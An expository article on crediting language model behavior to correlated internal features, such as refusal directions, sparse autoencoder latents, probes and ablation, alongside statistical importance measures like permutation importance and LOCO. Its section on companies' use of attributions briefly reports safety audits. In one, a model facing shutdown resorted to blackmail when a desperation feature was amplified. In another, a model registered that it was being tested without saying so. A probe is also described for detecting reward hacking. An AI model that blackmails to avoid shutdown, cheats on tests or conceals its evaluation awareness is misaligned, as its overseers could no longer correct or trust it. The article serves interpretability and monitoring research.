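# Attributing Model Behavior to Correlated Internal Features

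## Internal features and how behavior is credited to them

Feature attribution, in the study of language models, means explaining a model's behavior by a property represented inside it. For example, suppose a chat model declines to explain how to make a poison. A researcher finds a quantity inside the network that is high on such requests, removes it, sees the refusals stop, and concludes that this quantity produces refusal. Researchers have made similar claims about sycophancy (agreeing with or flattering the user) and cheating on tests. These claims are hard to verify because properties inside a network tend to be correlated. A model that represents a request as harmful usually also represents it as illegal and as something to decline. Statisticians have long struggled with correlated predictors, and much of what they learned applies here. The main difference is that a researcher can inspect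 a network and alter it while it runs.

### Reading a feature

A language model handles text as a sequence of tokens, which are words or pieces of words. At each token, every layer produces a list of numbers called activations, often several thousand long. Most of the work discussed here concerns the residual stream, a list of numbers that each layer takes as input and adds its output to. After the last layer, the model converts that list into logits, one score for each possible next token.

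A feature is a property that the model represents in its activations, such as "this text is in French". Researchers usually assume that a feature corresponds to a direction, a vector v in activation space. If v has length 1 and h is the activation, the projection vᵀh measures how strongly the feature is present. The simplest way to find a direction is to subtract averages. Miró López-Feliu and Ozbayoglu (2026), in *From Trait Vectors to Circuits*, obtained a refusal direction for the open model Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct by taking the difference between its average layer 15 activations on 128 harmful prompts and on 128 harmless ones.

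Other units of analysis need no such contrast. A neuron is a single unit of the network, and Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, point out that each neuron in a model's feed-forward layers adds its activation times one fixed vector to the residual stream, so every neuron comes with a direction of its own. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a second, smaller network that learns a large dictionary of directions and rewrites each activation as a sum of a few of them:

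h ≈ b + f₁d₁ + f₂d₂ + … , with most of the fᵢ equal to zero.

Each dictionary entry is a latent, with an activation fᵢ and a decoder direction dᵢ. Training penalises both the reconstruction error and the total size of the fᵢ, which pushes most of them to zero and can merge or split concepts that occur together in the training text. A probe is a simple classifier or regression that learns to predict one chosen property from the activations and, unlike an SAE, needs labels. In *From Isolation to Entanglement*, Mueller, Lee and colleagues (2025) tested both methods on concepts they had planted in the data and found that probes recovered the concepts considerably better than SAEs did.

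All of these methods read information from the model's activations. An accurate probe or an active latent shows that the information is present, but not whether any later layer uses it.

### Changing a feature

Researchers test whether a model uses a feature by intervening on it. In ablation, they replace the feature's activation with an uninformative value and measure how the output changes. *Evaluating the Causal Faithfulness of SHAP as a Candidate Attribution Method* (2026), which tests one method for dividing credit, describes ablating an SAE latent by encoding the activation, setting the latent to zero, and decoding. Steering follows the same steps but adds a positive or negative amount to the latent instead of setting it to zero. Both need a baseline run that encodes and decodes without any edit, because an SAE's reconstruction is imperfect and the reconstruction error alone can change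 the output. Ablation can also use replacement values other than zero, and the choice affects the result.

For a plain direction, the experimenter subtracts the activation's projection onto it. When Miró López-Feliu and Ozbayoglu did this for the refusal direction at layer 15, across all prompt tokens, the mean log-odds of refusal on 64 harmful prompts fell from 4.9 to −4.1, where zero means even odds.

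Activation patching replaces an activation with its value on another input, such as a harmless request worded almost like the harmful one. Repeating this over many components helps researchers find a circuit, a set of components and connections said to carry out a behavior. Gradient methods approximate the same search with less computation. Miró López-Feliu and Ozbayoglu used one to look for the connections that build up the refusal projection before layer 15. They removed the refusal direction throughout the network, then restored normal values to 699 of 260,956 candidate connections, which recovered 98.8% of the projection. They caution that this circuit undoes one particular kind of damage, and that the model may form the projection from ordinary text in some other way.

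### Direct and total effect

A feature can affect the output directly, by raising the logits of certain tokens, and indirectly, by changing features in later layers. The total effect of a feature is the change in output when an experimenter sets the feature to a new value and lets everything downstream respond. The direct effect is the change when the experimenter holds certain later features at their old values. Suppose an output is Y = cX₂ + bX₁, and X₁ equals aX₂ plus noise. Raising X₂ by 1 then has a total effect of c + ab and a direct effect of c with X₁ held fixed. The direct effect depends on which later features are held fixed, so a report of a direct effect is incomplete unless it lists them.

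Two features can respond to the same concept and promote the same tokens but affect different answers. In *Circuits Updates*, Goel, Kauvar and Turner (2026) at Anthropic asked a model for the color of grass and found two dictionary features that fired on the question and on other text about green, and that directly raised the scores of "green" tokens. Inhibiting the first changed the answer from green to red, while inhibiting the second had no effect. The second feature fed into later features for hexadecimal color codes, and when the researchers asked for the hex value of green instead, inhibiting it changed the answer to the code for blue.

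They then checked whether such differences are predictable, using ten groups of three to five lookalike features of which only one changed the answer. A Claude model ranked the features in each group. A perfect ranking scores 0, and random ordering averages 0.5. The model scored 0.457 when shown the texts on which each feature fires most strongly. Adding the tokens that each feature directly promotes barely helped (0.446), while adding the later features it feeds into brought the score to 0.381. Ten groups is a small sample and 0.381 is still poor, but the result fits the grass example, in that much of these features' effect went through other features.

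### Four relations called entanglement

Researchers often describe two features as entangled, but the word covers at least four relations. The features' activations may vary together across inputs, or their directions may not be perpendicular. One feature may cause the other, or each may be able to replace the other, so that a behavior persists if either one is removed. Exactly one of these relations holds in each of the four small cases below, which shows that none implies another.

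*Correlation.* Mueller and colleagues generated sentences from a grammar in which a hidden common cause could make positive sentiment more likely when the topic was science. If a model represents both properties, its features for them will be correlated on such text. This is true even if the model stores the features along perpendicular directions, computes each from different words, and produces an output that depends only on sentiment.

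*Overlapping directions.* Suppose two features have directions v₁ = (1, 0) and v₂ = (0.6, 0.8) in a two-dimensional activation space. Their cosine is 0.6, so adding one unit along v₁ raises the projection onto v₂ by 0.6. Networks probably tolerate such interference because they represent more features than they have dimensions (superposition). The two projections can still be uncorrelated, because their correlation depends on the inputs as well as the angle between the vectors. Their covariance is v₁ᵀΣv₂, where Σ is the covariance matrix of the activations. If the two coordinates each have variance 1 and their correlation is −0.75, the covariance of the projections is 0.6 − 0.8 × 0.75 = 0. If the model also computes neither feature from the other, and the behavior needs both, the remaining two relations are absent too.

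*Causation.* One feature can affect another without being correlated with it. Let C and E be independent quantities with variance 1, let X₂ = C + E, and let the network compute X₁ = X₂ − 2C. Raising X₂ by 1 while holding C fixed raises X₁ by 1. But X₁ equals E − C, which has zero correlation with C + E. The same pattern can occur with a thermostat. The heater warms the room but runs hardest on cold days, so heater output and room temperature may be uncorrelated. The directions can again be perpendicular, and if the output depends only on X₁, X₂ cannot compensate for the loss of X₁.

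One feature can *replace* another in producing a behavior. For example, a model might refuse when a request asks for malware or contains a threat, with an independent feature for each and perpendicular feature directions. If a request does both, the model still refuses when either feature alone is deleted.

In trained networks these relations do occur together, which is presumably why one word came to cover them all. Prieto, Stevinson and colleagues (2026), in *From Data Statistics to Feature Geometry*, trained small networks to compress word-occurrence data from internet text and found that the networks arranged correlated features by how often they were active together, so that the overlap between directions helped the reconstruction. Inferring correlation from overlap, or overlap from correlation, is still risky, partly because the overlap depends on the metric chosen for the space, as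 *Gauge Freedom and Metric Dependence in Neural Representation Spaces* (2026) stresses. Separate directions do not guarantee separate effects either. In Mueller and colleagues' steering tests, the effect of pushing two SAE latents at once was almost exactly the sum of their separate effects, which the researchers took as a sign that the latents act on different subspaces, but most latents still shifted several concepts besides the intended one.

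### One correlation, two causal structures

The running example is a model whose refusal score Y equals the feature X₁ ("refuse"). A second feature, X₂ ("harm recognised"), has a correlation of 0.9 with X₁. Both features have mean 0 and variance 1.

In version A, a common cause C (say, a cluster of alarming words in the prompt) drives both features, and nothing downstream uses X₂:

X₁ = √0.9·C + √0.1·E₁ and X₂ = √0.9·C + √0.1·E₂.

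In version B, the model first recognises harm and then computes refusal from it:

X₁ = 0.9·X₂ + √0.19·E.

All the C and E terms are independent normal variables with variance 1. X₁, X₂ and Y have the same joint distribution in both versions, so recording them on any number of prompts can't distinguish the versions.

| | Version A | Version B |
|---|---|---|
| Correlation of X₁ and X₂ | 0.9 | 0.9 |
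| Best prediction of Y from X₂ alone | 0.9·X₂ | 0.9·X₂ |
| Total effect on Y of raising X₂ by 1 | 0 | 0.9 |
| Direct effect, with X₁ fixed | 0 | 0 |

X₂ therefore deserves no credit for causing refusal in version A but considerable credit in version B, where it acts entirely through X₁. More data of the same kind will not distinguish the two versions. *When does a scaling result justify a different allocation?* (2026), a review of evidence about how to allocate resources to AI systems, uses a similar pair of causal models to derive a lower bound on the error. With correlation ρ and an intervention that sets the variable to x, no estimator that sees only passive observations can guarantee a mean squared error below (ρx)²/4. Here that is 0.2025, the squared error from guessing 0.45, halfway between the two answers. *What Do Sparse Autoencoder Feature Discovery Scores Identify?* (2026) proves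 a related result for the scores that researchers use to select SAE latents. The recorded activations do not determine the size or even the sign of an edit's first-order effect unless the average edit is a combination of differences already present among those activations.

Someone with access to the network can do better. The same paper notes that gradients supply the missing information, and in the running example a single experiment is enough: setting X₂ to a new value, running the rest of the model, and checking whether Y changes. The edit must change only X₂, though. If the directions of the two features had a cosine of 0.6, adding one unit along the harm direction would also raise the refusal projection by 0.6. Y would then rise in version A too, and the overlap could be mistaken for causation.

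Rewording prompts is a weaker way to separate the two features than editing activations, since a more harmful request will usually change both at once. *The Attribution Impossibility* (2026) gives a lower bound on the number of samples needed to separate two features' causal effects when an intervention leaves their correlation ρ intact. The bound grows in proportion to 1/(1 − ρ)², so raising the correlation from 0.9 to 0.99 multiplies it by a hundred.

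Real models may well differ in which version they resemble. In *Refusal Reads Only a Slice of What the Model Knows*, Reblitz-Richardson (2026) patched activations between 42 pairs of matched requests in the open model OLMo-3 and found that refusal responds to a single harm direction, which looks more like version B. The same test on Llama-3.1-8B pointed to a broader range of moral content.

### What depends on the credit

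Companies already act on such attributions. *Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, 2026) describes how Anthropic's interpretability team has shifted from trying to explain networks completely to work that can help safety immediately or within about 18 months. This work includes monitoring a model's activations as it runs and investigating why Claude misbehaved in particular incidents. One reason for the shift is that newer models do more of their reasoning without writing it down, which makes it harder to catch problems by reading their output.

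Audits before release use the same kind of evidence. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, translated activations into English during the audit of Claude Opus 4.6 and found cases where the model internally represented its situation as a test without mentioning this in its output. In another audit, Goel and colleagues tested several features that all seemed to concern desperation, using a scenario in which a model about to be shut down could resort to blackmail. Amplifying one feature made the model resort to blackmail, while amplifying any of the others had no effect. The researchers interpreted the others as features for talk about desperation, in which case a monitor attached to one of them would have flagged the wrong texts.

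*Models know when they're reward hacking* (2026), from the interpretability company Goodfire, reports a direction that accompanies reward hacking, which means satisfying a test without doing the task. Goodfire's researchers built probes to detect it and suggest using them to pause training runs and to find the broken tasks that encourage cheating. To check whether the direction might be a spurious correlation, they looked, among other things, at which internet texts activate it most, and found texts about cheating and gamed metrics. This is good evidence about what the direction represents, but it doesn't distinguish version A from version B.

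The difference may not matter much for detection alone. A monitor on X₂ predicts refusal equally well in both versions as long as the correlation lasts, though in version A further training could change how the model refuses without changing X₂. The difference does matter for a fix. If a developer wants fewer needless refusals and trains the model to suppress X₂, leaving the rest of the network alone, Y will fall in version B but not in version A.

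## Why permuting one of several correlated predictors misleads

Statisticians met a simpler version of this problem when they asked which inputs, or predictors, a trained prediction model relies on. A common test is permutation importance, which shuffles one predictor's values among the data points and measures how much worse the model's predictions become. It is the closest statistical counterpart of ablation because it destroys the information in one feature and leaves everything else in place. When predictors are correlated, permutation importance can give a high score to one that has little or no effect.

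### How the score works

In 2001 the statistician Leo Breiman, in *Random Forests*, proposed the test for a model built from decision trees. A decision tree makes a prediction by asking a series of questions about the predictors, such as "is X₁ above 0.3?", and each question splits the data in two. A random forest combines the predictions of many trees, each grown on a different random sample of the data. The test also works for any other model, with the formula

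VIⱼ = Σᵢ [ L(yᵢ, f(xᵢ′)) − L(yᵢ, f(xᵢ)) ].

Here f is the trained model, xᵢ contains the predictor values for data point i, yᵢ is the true outcome, and L is the loss, such as squared error. The altered point xᵢ′ is xᵢ with its value for predictor j replaced by that of another data point chosen at random. To compute the score, an analyst records the model's loss, shuffles column j of the data table, runs the same model on the altered table, and subtracts the old loss from the new one. The analyst does not retrain the model, so the test takes little compute. The running example below reports averages, which are the scores divided by the number of data points.

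Breiman already saw that related predictors complicate the score. In a data set on diabetes, shuffling variable 2 raised the error by far the most, followed by variables 8 and 6. A forest that used only variable 2 had an error rate of 29.7%, compared with 23.1% for one that used all the variables. Adding variable 8 to variable 2 lowered the error only to 29.4%, while adding variable 6 instead lowered it to 26.4%. Breiman explained that variable 8 carries some of the same information as variable 2. If two predictors are identical, a forest uses each about equally often, so shuffling either one raises the error by the same amount, even though adding one to a model that already has the other doesn't improve it.

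### The linear case

For linear models the score has an exact meaning. Hooker and Mentch (2019), in *Please Stop Permuting Features*, prove that if f(x) = β₀ + β₁x₁ + … + βₚxₚ is a least-squares fit, the expected importance of predictor j, per data point, is

2βⱼ² · Var(Xⱼ).

Shuffling Xⱼ changes each prediction by βⱼ times the difference between the new value and the old one. Two independent draws from the same distribution have a mean squared difference of twice its variance, which gives the formula. Expanding the squared error also produces a term that multiplies this change by the model's original errors, but it averages to zero because least-squares errors are uncorrelated with every predictor. The derivation does not use the correlation between Xⱼ and the other predictors.

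In the running example, where Y equals X₁, a linear model that receives both features learns a coefficient of 1 for X₁ and 0 for X₂. Permuting X₁ therefore raises the expected squared error by 2, and permuting X₂ raises it by 0, whether their correlation is 0, 0.9 or 0.99. Y has a variance of 1, so always guessing its mean would give an expected squared error of only 1. Permuting X₁ produces a larger error because the model still applies its full coefficient to the wrong value of X₁.

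These scores describe the fitted formula correctly, but they are the same in version A, where a common cause drives both features, and in version B, where X₂ produces X₁. The linear model receives X₁ and X₂ as separate inputs, so shuffling X₂ leaves X₁ unchanged even in version B. The score for X₂ therefore reflects its direct effect with X₁ held fixed and omits the 0.9 that X₂ contributes through X₁ in version B.

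### Extrapolation

Because flexible models such as random forests and neural networks can learn curved relationships and interactions, the training data determine their behavior only where there are data, and shuffling one of several correlated predictors moves many points to where there are none. Hooker and Mentch give the example of a model that uses both sex and pregnancy. If an analyst shuffles the pregnancy column, the model must make predictions for pregnant men as often as for pregnant women. The training data include no pregnant men, so the model extrapolates, and those guesses affect the importance score for pregnancy.

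In the running example, X₁ and X₂ differ by more than 1.5 in fewer than one in a thousand ordinary data points, but in 29% of points after X₂ is shuffled. Suppose a flexible model returns exactly X₁ when the two features are within 1.5 of each other, and their average otherwise. Its mean squared error on ordinary data is about 0.0005, so the problem would barely show up in an accuracy test. Yet permuting X₂ raises the error by about 0.39, although Y does not depend on X₂. Almost all of this importance score comes from combinations of X₁ and X₂ that hardly ever occur in ordinary data.

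### Hooker and Mentch's simulation

To see whether this happens in practice, Hooker and Mentch generated data from a formula with known coefficients:

y = x₁ + x₂ + x₃ + x₄ + x₅ + 0·x₆ + 0.5x₇ + 0.8x₈ + 1.2x₉ + 1.5x₁₀ + noise.

Each predictor was uniform between 0 and 1, and the noise had a standard deviation of 0.1. All the predictors were independent except x₁ and x₂, which had a correlation parameter of either 0 or 0.9. The researchers trained three models on 2,000 observations: a random forest, a neural network with one hidden layer of 20 units, and a linear model. They averaged the importance ranks over repeated simulations. Based on the coefficients, x₁ to x₅ should tie in importance, and x₉ and x₁₀ should rank above them.

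With no correlation, all three models produced this order. At a correlation of 0.9, the forest and the neural network ranked x₁ and x₂ above x₃, x₄ and x₅, and often above x₉, even though x₉ has a larger coefficient. The linear model's ranking did not change.

More data only partly corrected the inflated ranks. In a second experiment, Hooker and Mentch lowered the coefficients of x₁ and x₂ to 0.8 and varied the sample size from 100 to 5,000. The inflation disappeared in larger samples when the correlation was weak. When it was strong, the ranks fell as the sample grew but stayed at 5 or above, where 1 is the least important, even though the coefficients imply an average rank of 4.

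A smaller experiment shows how a forest comes to credit an irrelevant predictor. Hooker and Mentch trained forests on 200 points with y = x₁ + noise and a correlation of 0.9 between x₁ and x₂, so the data lay along a diagonal band. Within the band, the forest's predictions depended almost entirely on x₁, but away from it they depended on both predictors. A point with a low x₁ and a high x₂ falls in a corner with no training data, so each tree has to group it with training points from one end of the band or the other. Because x₂ is nearly a copy of x₁, some trees happen to split on x₂, and these trees group the point with the high end and predict a high y. Shuffling x₂ creates many such points, so x₂ looks important.

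Another explanation is needed for why both members of a pair with equal effects rise in the ranking. Hooker and Mentch suggest that the pair's joint signal is stronger when the data lie along a diagonal, so more of the trees' splits use at least one of the two. They attribute the distortion in neural networks to instability. When they trained 100 networks on the same kind of data, predictions varied far more from network to network outside the band than inside it, and such variation raises the error after shuffling.

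Hooker and Mentch conclude that a large distortion needs both correlated predictors and a flexible model, but even the combination does not always produce one. Borgonovo, Cappelli and colleagues repeated the ten-predictor test with different software in *Trustworthy Feature Importance Avoids Unrestricted Permutations* (2026). Their forest again inflated the correlated pair's scores, but their neural network, which explained about 99% of the variance in new data, gave the pair nearly the same scores as when the predictors were uncorrelated. The network presumably extrapolated in a nearly straight line, which is correct when the true relationship is linear.

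The errors can also affect which predictors an analyst keeps. A common way to choose genes for a diagnostic test is to drop the least important predictor, refit the model and repeat. If the scores are inflated, this procedure can keep several near-copies of one weak predictor and discard stronger ones. In real data on hourly bicycle rentals, Hooker and Mentch found that temperature ranked high under a forest's standard permutation score but quite low when they retrained the forest after shuffling the temperature values.

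### Explaining the world or explaining the model

Hooker, Mentch and Zhou (2019) separate two effects of correlation in *Unrestricted Permutation forces Extrapolation*, a later version of the same work. The first follows from how the score is defined. Permutation treats each predictor as able to vary alone, even when the formula is known exactly, and whether that is appropriate depends on the application. The second is the error that arises when the score is applied to a fitted model that extrapolates badly. Their criticism mainly concerns this error, because they want to learn about the process that generated the data. They contrast this goal with a "model audit", which takes the trained model as given and only describes its behavior.

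Research on the internals of a language model is mostly auditing in this sense. The network is itself the thing to be explained, so there is no true formula behind it that could make its scores biased. This removes one objection to permutation, but extrapolation remains a problem. In the flexible model above, 0.39 accurately measures the effect of shuffling X₂, but it is a poor guide to the role of X₂ on ordinary data, where the model uses X₂ in fewer than one in a thousand cases.

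Researchers also disagree about whether high scores for correlated predictors are a fault. Suppose a model's output is X₁ + X₂. By the linear theorem, each feature scores 2 even when the two are almost perfect copies and either could nearly replace the other. *Reliable Explanations or Random Noise?* (2026), which tests explanation methods against a list of requirements, treats this kind of result as a violation. However, Nicodemus, Malley and colleagues (2010), in *The behaviour of random forest permutation-based variable importance measures under predictor correlation*, found no bias in the unscaled score when no predictor affected the outcome. They argue that higher scores for correlated predictors can be useful, for example in genetics, where a cluster of high-scoring markers can help locate the variant that matters.

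### What Strobl and colleagues found in random forests

Much of the earlier evidence concerns random forests, where correlation affects how the trees are built as well as the shuffling. Strobl, Boulesteix and colleagues (2008), in *Conditional variable importance for random forests*, simulated twelve predictors. The first four had correlations of 0.9 with one another and coefficients of 5, 5, 2 and 0. The next four were independent and had coefficients of −5, −5, −2 and 0, so each correlated predictor had an uncorrelated counterpart with an effect of the same size. The standard permutation score greatly overstated the importance of the correlated group.

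This happens partly because a tree's first split depends on how each predictor relates to the outcome on its own. The fourth predictor has no effect of its own, but its covariance with the outcome is 0.9 × (5 + 5 + 2) = 10.8. The fifth predictor has a coefficient of −5, but its covariance with the outcome is only −5. When several candidate predictors were available, the trees split first on the fourth more often than on the fifth. Later splits partly corrected this bias, because by then a tree had often already split on one of the truly influential predictors.

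Shuffling also adds its own distortion because it breaks both the predictor's link to the outcome and its link to the other predictors. Strobl and colleagues point out that breaking either link can raise the error, although only the link to the outcome is of interest. They proposed shuffling a predictor only among data points with similar values of the other predictors, which reduced the preference for correlated predictors but did not remove it.

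Hooker and Mentch also cite an earlier paper by the same group, *Bias in random forest variable importance measures* (Strobl, Boulesteix and colleagues, 2007), as evidence about correlation, but its simulations used five independent predictors, one continuous and four with between 2 and 20 categories. When no predictor was informative, the permutation scores averaged about zero, but those of the 20-category predictor varied the most from run to run. When the two-category predictor carried a weak signal, the standard forest ranked it first in only 19% of runs, about the 20% expected from random guessing. Permutation rankings can therefore be unreliable even when predictors are not correlated.

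### Restricting the shuffle

If extrapolation is the problem, an obvious remedy is to allow only replacement values that fit the rest of the data point. Borgonovo and colleagues propose a way to do this with a Gaussian transformation:

1. Convert each predictor to a normal distribution by rank, so that its median becomes 0 and its extremes become the tails.
2. Predict the transformed predictor from all the others, and record the residuals, the part that the prediction misses.
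3. Shuffle the residuals among the data points and add them back to the predictions.
4. Convert the results back to the original scale.

The new value keeps the part that can be predicted from the other predictors, and only the remainder is random. Step 4 keeps the new value within the range seen in the data. Borgonovo and colleagues prove that the altered points follow the same distribution as the real ones if the transformed predictors are jointly normal (a Gaussian copula). Their second proposal replaces steps 2 and 3 with knockoffs, synthetic copies of the predictors that reproduce their correlations.

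On the ten-predictor test, both methods brought the scores of the linear model and the neural network close to their target values, while the forest's scores varied more. The test was favorable because Hooker and Mentch generated their data from the kind of distribution that the proof assumes.

Results on real data were more mixed. Borgonovo and colleagues fitted three models to a data set of Boston house prices. A linear regression with added terms for pairs of predictors, to which the simple linear theorem does not apply, extrapolated worst. Its most important predictor under ordinary permutation was the share of land zoned for large lots, with a score of about 220. The prices have a variance of only 84, so shuffling this one column produced far larger errors than guessing the average price for every house would. The Gaussian method cut the score to 0.72, but knockoffs cut it only to 54.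 Both methods are supposed to estimate the same quantity, so at least one was far off. Ordinary permutation inflated the neural network's top scores several times over but did not change which predictors ranked highest, and it affected the random forest much less.

Restricting the shuffle also changes what the score measures. In the ten-predictor test, the target values depend on the correlation as well as the coefficients. Without correlation, the target for x₁ is 0.167, which matches the linear theorem. At a correlation of 0.9 it falls to 0.033, below the 0.044 of x₇, whose coefficient is only half as large. Similarly, in the running example, a restricted shuffle lowers the score of X₁ from 2 to 0.38 because X₂ already predicts most of X₁, even though Y still equals X₁. *Measuring Variable Importance via Accumulated Local Effects* (2025) describes such scores as underestimates. They do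 underestimate how strongly the output depends on X₁, but they correctly measure what X₁ adds for someone who already knows X₂.

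## Importance conditional on the other features

X₂ already predicts most of X₁. To measure what X₁ adds beyond X₂, an analyst can restrict the shuffle, as Borgonovo and colleagues did, or remove X₁, train a new model without it, and see how much worse the predictions become. The second method is called LOCO, for "leave out covariates" (covariates are predictors). Both methods estimate the same quantity, which can be close to zero even for a feature that determines the output.

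### Leaving a feature out

Verdinelli and Wasserman (2023), in *Feature Importance*, define the LOCO score of feature j as

LOCOⱼ = E[(Y − μ₋ⱼ(X))²] − E[(Y − μ(X))²].

Here μ(X) is the best possible prediction of Y from all the features, which is the average of Y among cases with those feature values, and μ₋ⱼ(X) is the best prediction from all the features except j. The score is therefore the rise in expected squared error from dropping feature j. Dividing it by the variance of Y gives the fall in R², the share of the variance that the predictions explain. In practice, an analyst fits one model with feature j and one without it on part of the data, then compares their errors on another part.

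Conditional permutation needs only one model of Y. The analyst replaces Xⱼ with a random draw from the values it takes when the other features are as they are, and measures the rise in error. Du, Roeder and Wasserman (2026), in *Disentangled Feature Importance*, give a short proof that for squared error this rise is exactly twice the LOCO score:

1. Hold the other features at fixed values. Xⱼ can still vary, so the prediction μ(X) varies too, with some variance V.
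2. Without Xⱼ, the best an analyst can do is predict the average of μ(X). The extra squared error is V.
3. Under conditional permutation, the analyst uses a second, independent draw of μ(X) in place of the first. Two independent draws have a mean squared difference of twice their variance, so the extra squared error is 2V.
4. Averaging over the values of the other features gives LOCO in one case and twice LOCO in the other.

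In the running example, X₁ scored 0.38 under the restricted shuffle, so its LOCO score is 0.19. Many researchers halve the conditional permutation score so that it matches the LOCO score. With losses other than squared error, the two may differ even after halving.

*A Principled Approach for Defining and Comparing Variable Importance Measures* (Reyero Lobo, Neuvial and Thirion, 2025) lists several equivalent formulas for the quantity, which researchers in sensitivity analysis call the total Sobol' index, and argues that refitting and shuffling are two ways to estimate it. Some textbooks instead treat the two methods as incomparable, because shuffling explains one trained model while refitting also involves the training algorithm. The paper's argument requires the trained model to approach the best predictor. In an audit, this holds automatically if Y is the network's own output and the listed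 features fully determine it, because the best predictor of Y is then the network's own function.

The estimates can still differ on limited data. Reyero Lobo and colleagues point out that conditional permutation gives an irrelevant feature a score near zero if either the model of Y or the method of drawing replacement values is accurate. If the model ignores the feature, replacing its values can't change the predictions. If the draws are accurate, the altered data have the same distribution as the real data, so the average error stays the same even when the model wrongly uses the feature.

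### The linear case

Suppose μ(X) is a sum of terms βⱼXⱼ. With the other features fixed, only the term βⱼXⱼ can vary, so

LOCOⱼ = βⱼ² · E[(Xⱼ − νⱼ)²],

where νⱼ is the average of Xⱼ given the other features. The score is the squared coefficient times the variance of Xⱼ that the other features leave unexplained.

In the running example, X₁ has a coefficient of 1, and the best prediction of X₁ from X₂ is ρX₂, which leaves 1 − ρ² of its variance unexplained. The LOCO score of X₁ is therefore 0.19 at a correlation of 0.9, about 0.02 at 0.99, and 0 at 1, although Y equals X₁ in every case. If Y also included an independent feature with variance 1 and a coefficient of 0.15, that feature would score 0.0225 and outrank X₁ at a correlation of 0.99.

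Bladen, Cutler and Wisler (2025), in *Mathematical Theory of Collinearity Effects on Machine Learning Variable Importance Measures*, compare LOCO with ordinary permutation in linear regressions where all the predictors are equally correlated. They describe ordinary permutation as measuring predictive sensitivity, or how far the predictions move when the feature changes, and LOCO as measuring model necessity, or how well a model can do without the feature. Regression tables show the same contrast. The coefficient measures sensitivity, while the t-statistic (the coefficient divided by its standard error) shrinks when other predictors carry the same information. In their setting, the square root of the LOCO score equals the t-statistic up to a constant that depends on the sample size and the noise.

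Their derivation uses a conjecture about how much of the lost coefficient each remaining predictor absorbs after refitting. But the resulting formula agrees with the general linear rule above, so the conclusion does not depend on the conjecture. In simulations with 3 to 12 predictors, linear regressions matched the theory closely. Random forests showed the same trends, but their LOCO scores tended to be below the theoretical values when the predictors were weakly related and above them when the predictors were strongly related. The simulated outcomes were all linear, so these results provide little evidence about how well the formulas work for curved relationships.

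Features can also make each other redundant without being correlated. Du and colleagues give an example in which one feature is the square of another. Suppose X₂ is symmetric around zero, X₁ = X₂², and Y = X₁. The correlation between X₁ and X₂ is zero, because large values of X₁ occur equally often with positive and negative X₂. Yet X₂ determines X₁ exactly, so an analyst can drop either feature without losing accuracy, and both have a LOCO score of 0.

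A score of 0 also does not show whether a network uses the feature. Like ordinary permutation, LOCO gives X₂ a score of 0 in both version A and version B. X₂ does affect refusal in version B, but LOCO still gives it a score of 0 there because X₁ already contains everything that X₂ contributes.

### Correlation distortion and three axioms

When a score changes because of a feature's correlation with other features, and not because of how the output depends on it, Verdinelli and Wasserman speak of correlation distortion. They accept that a low LOCO score for X₁ is a correct statement about prediction. Their concern is that a reader will take it to mean that the output hardly depends on X₁. To rule this out, they propose three axioms for an importance score:

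- *Functional dependence.* The score is zero if and only if μ does not depend on the feature.
- *Freedom from correlation.* The score can depend on how Y responds to the features, on the feature's own distribution, and on the joint distribution of the others, but not on how the feature varies together with the others.
- *Linear agreement.* If μ is linear, the score is βⱼ².

They call the third axiom debatable and say that their main conclusions do not depend on it. LOCO violates the second and third axioms, as the running example shows.

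A simple repair is to divide LOCO by the variance of the feature that the others leave unexplained:

normalized LOCOⱼ = LOCOⱼ / E[(Xⱼ − νⱼ)²].

In a linear model, this cancels the effect of correlation and leaves βⱼ². In the running example, X₁ scores 0.19/0.19 = 1 and X₂ scores 0, and these scores are the same at any correlation below 1.

In nonlinear models, normalizing can overcorrect. Suppose Y = X₁², where X₁ and X₂ are normal with variance 1. The ordinary LOCO score of X₁ is 2 when the features are independent and 0.69 when their correlation is 0.9. The normalized score rises from 2 to 3.62, although Y still depends on X₁ in the same way.

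Decorrelated LOCO satisfies all three axioms. Verdinelli and Wasserman (2021), in *Decorrelated Variable Importance*, introduced it as the answer to a counterfactual question: what would the LOCO score be if the feature were independent of the others and Y still responded to the features in the same way? An analyst computes it as follows:

1. Pair every observed value of the feature with every observed combination of the other features, whether or not the two occur together.
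2. Compute the prediction μ for each pair.
3. For each combination of the other features, take the variance of the predictions over all values of the feature.
4. Average these variances and, in the 2023 version, divide by the variance of the feature.

In the running example, the score for X₁ is again 1 and the score for X₂ is 0. When Y = X₁², the score for X₁ is 2 at every correlation.

### The cost of removing correlation

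Verdinelli and Wasserman nevertheless call the correction a "Faustian bargain", because removing the influence of correlation from the score makes the score much harder to estimate.

Part of the difficulty is that many of the artificial pairs never occur in the data, so the model must extrapolate, as Hooker and Mentch found with ordinary permutation. Estimating μ with the flexible model considered earlier would give X₂ a decorrelated score of about 0.23, when its true score is 0. The LOCO estimate would be within 0.001 of the truth, because LOCO uses only combinations that occur in the data.

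Errors in the fitted model also affect the decorrelated score more than LOCO. The bias of a LOCO estimate is proportional to the square of the model's error, while the bias of a decorrelated estimate is proportional to the error itself. If the fitted function is typically off by 0.1, the biases are on the order of 0.01 and 0.1, respectively. Confidence intervals for the decorrelated score can therefore miss the true value even in large samples. In theory, this bias can be corrected, but the correction requires dividing by an estimate of how common each combination of features is. That estimate is least reliable when the features are strongly correlated, which is when the correction is most needed. Verdinelli and Wasserman (2021) suggested assuming a simpler form for μ instead, such as one that is linear in the feature of interest but unrestricted in the others. This makes estimation easier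 but adds error if the assumed form is wrong.

When two features are perfectly correlated, the data do not determine the decorrelated score. If X₁ and X₂ are always equal, the formulas X₁, X₂ and 2X₁ − X₂ make the same predictions on every data point, but the decorrelated score of X₁ is 1 under the first formula, 0 under the second and 4 under the third. Normalized LOCO becomes 0/0. Verdinelli and Wasserman think it is better to conclude that the importance of X₁ can't be estimated than to report a LOCO score of 0, though they concede this is a matter of opinion.

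These problems are less severe for a researcher who can run a network on any combination of internal features. The researcher does not need to estimate the function, and editing X₁ but not X₂ would show which of the three formulas the network computes. However, such edits still create unusual combinations, so the result may describe behavior that ordinary inputs never produce.

Verdinelli and Wasserman tested the scores in four simulations with 1,000 data points each. Overall, the decorrelated score changed least as the correlation rose, but its estimate was much too low in the fourth simulation. There, Y depended on one feature, and a second feature was three times the square of the first plus noise, so nearly all real data points lay along a curve and most of the artificial pairs lay far from it. They recommend normalized LOCO for general use, mainly because it is simple and avoids regions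 without data.

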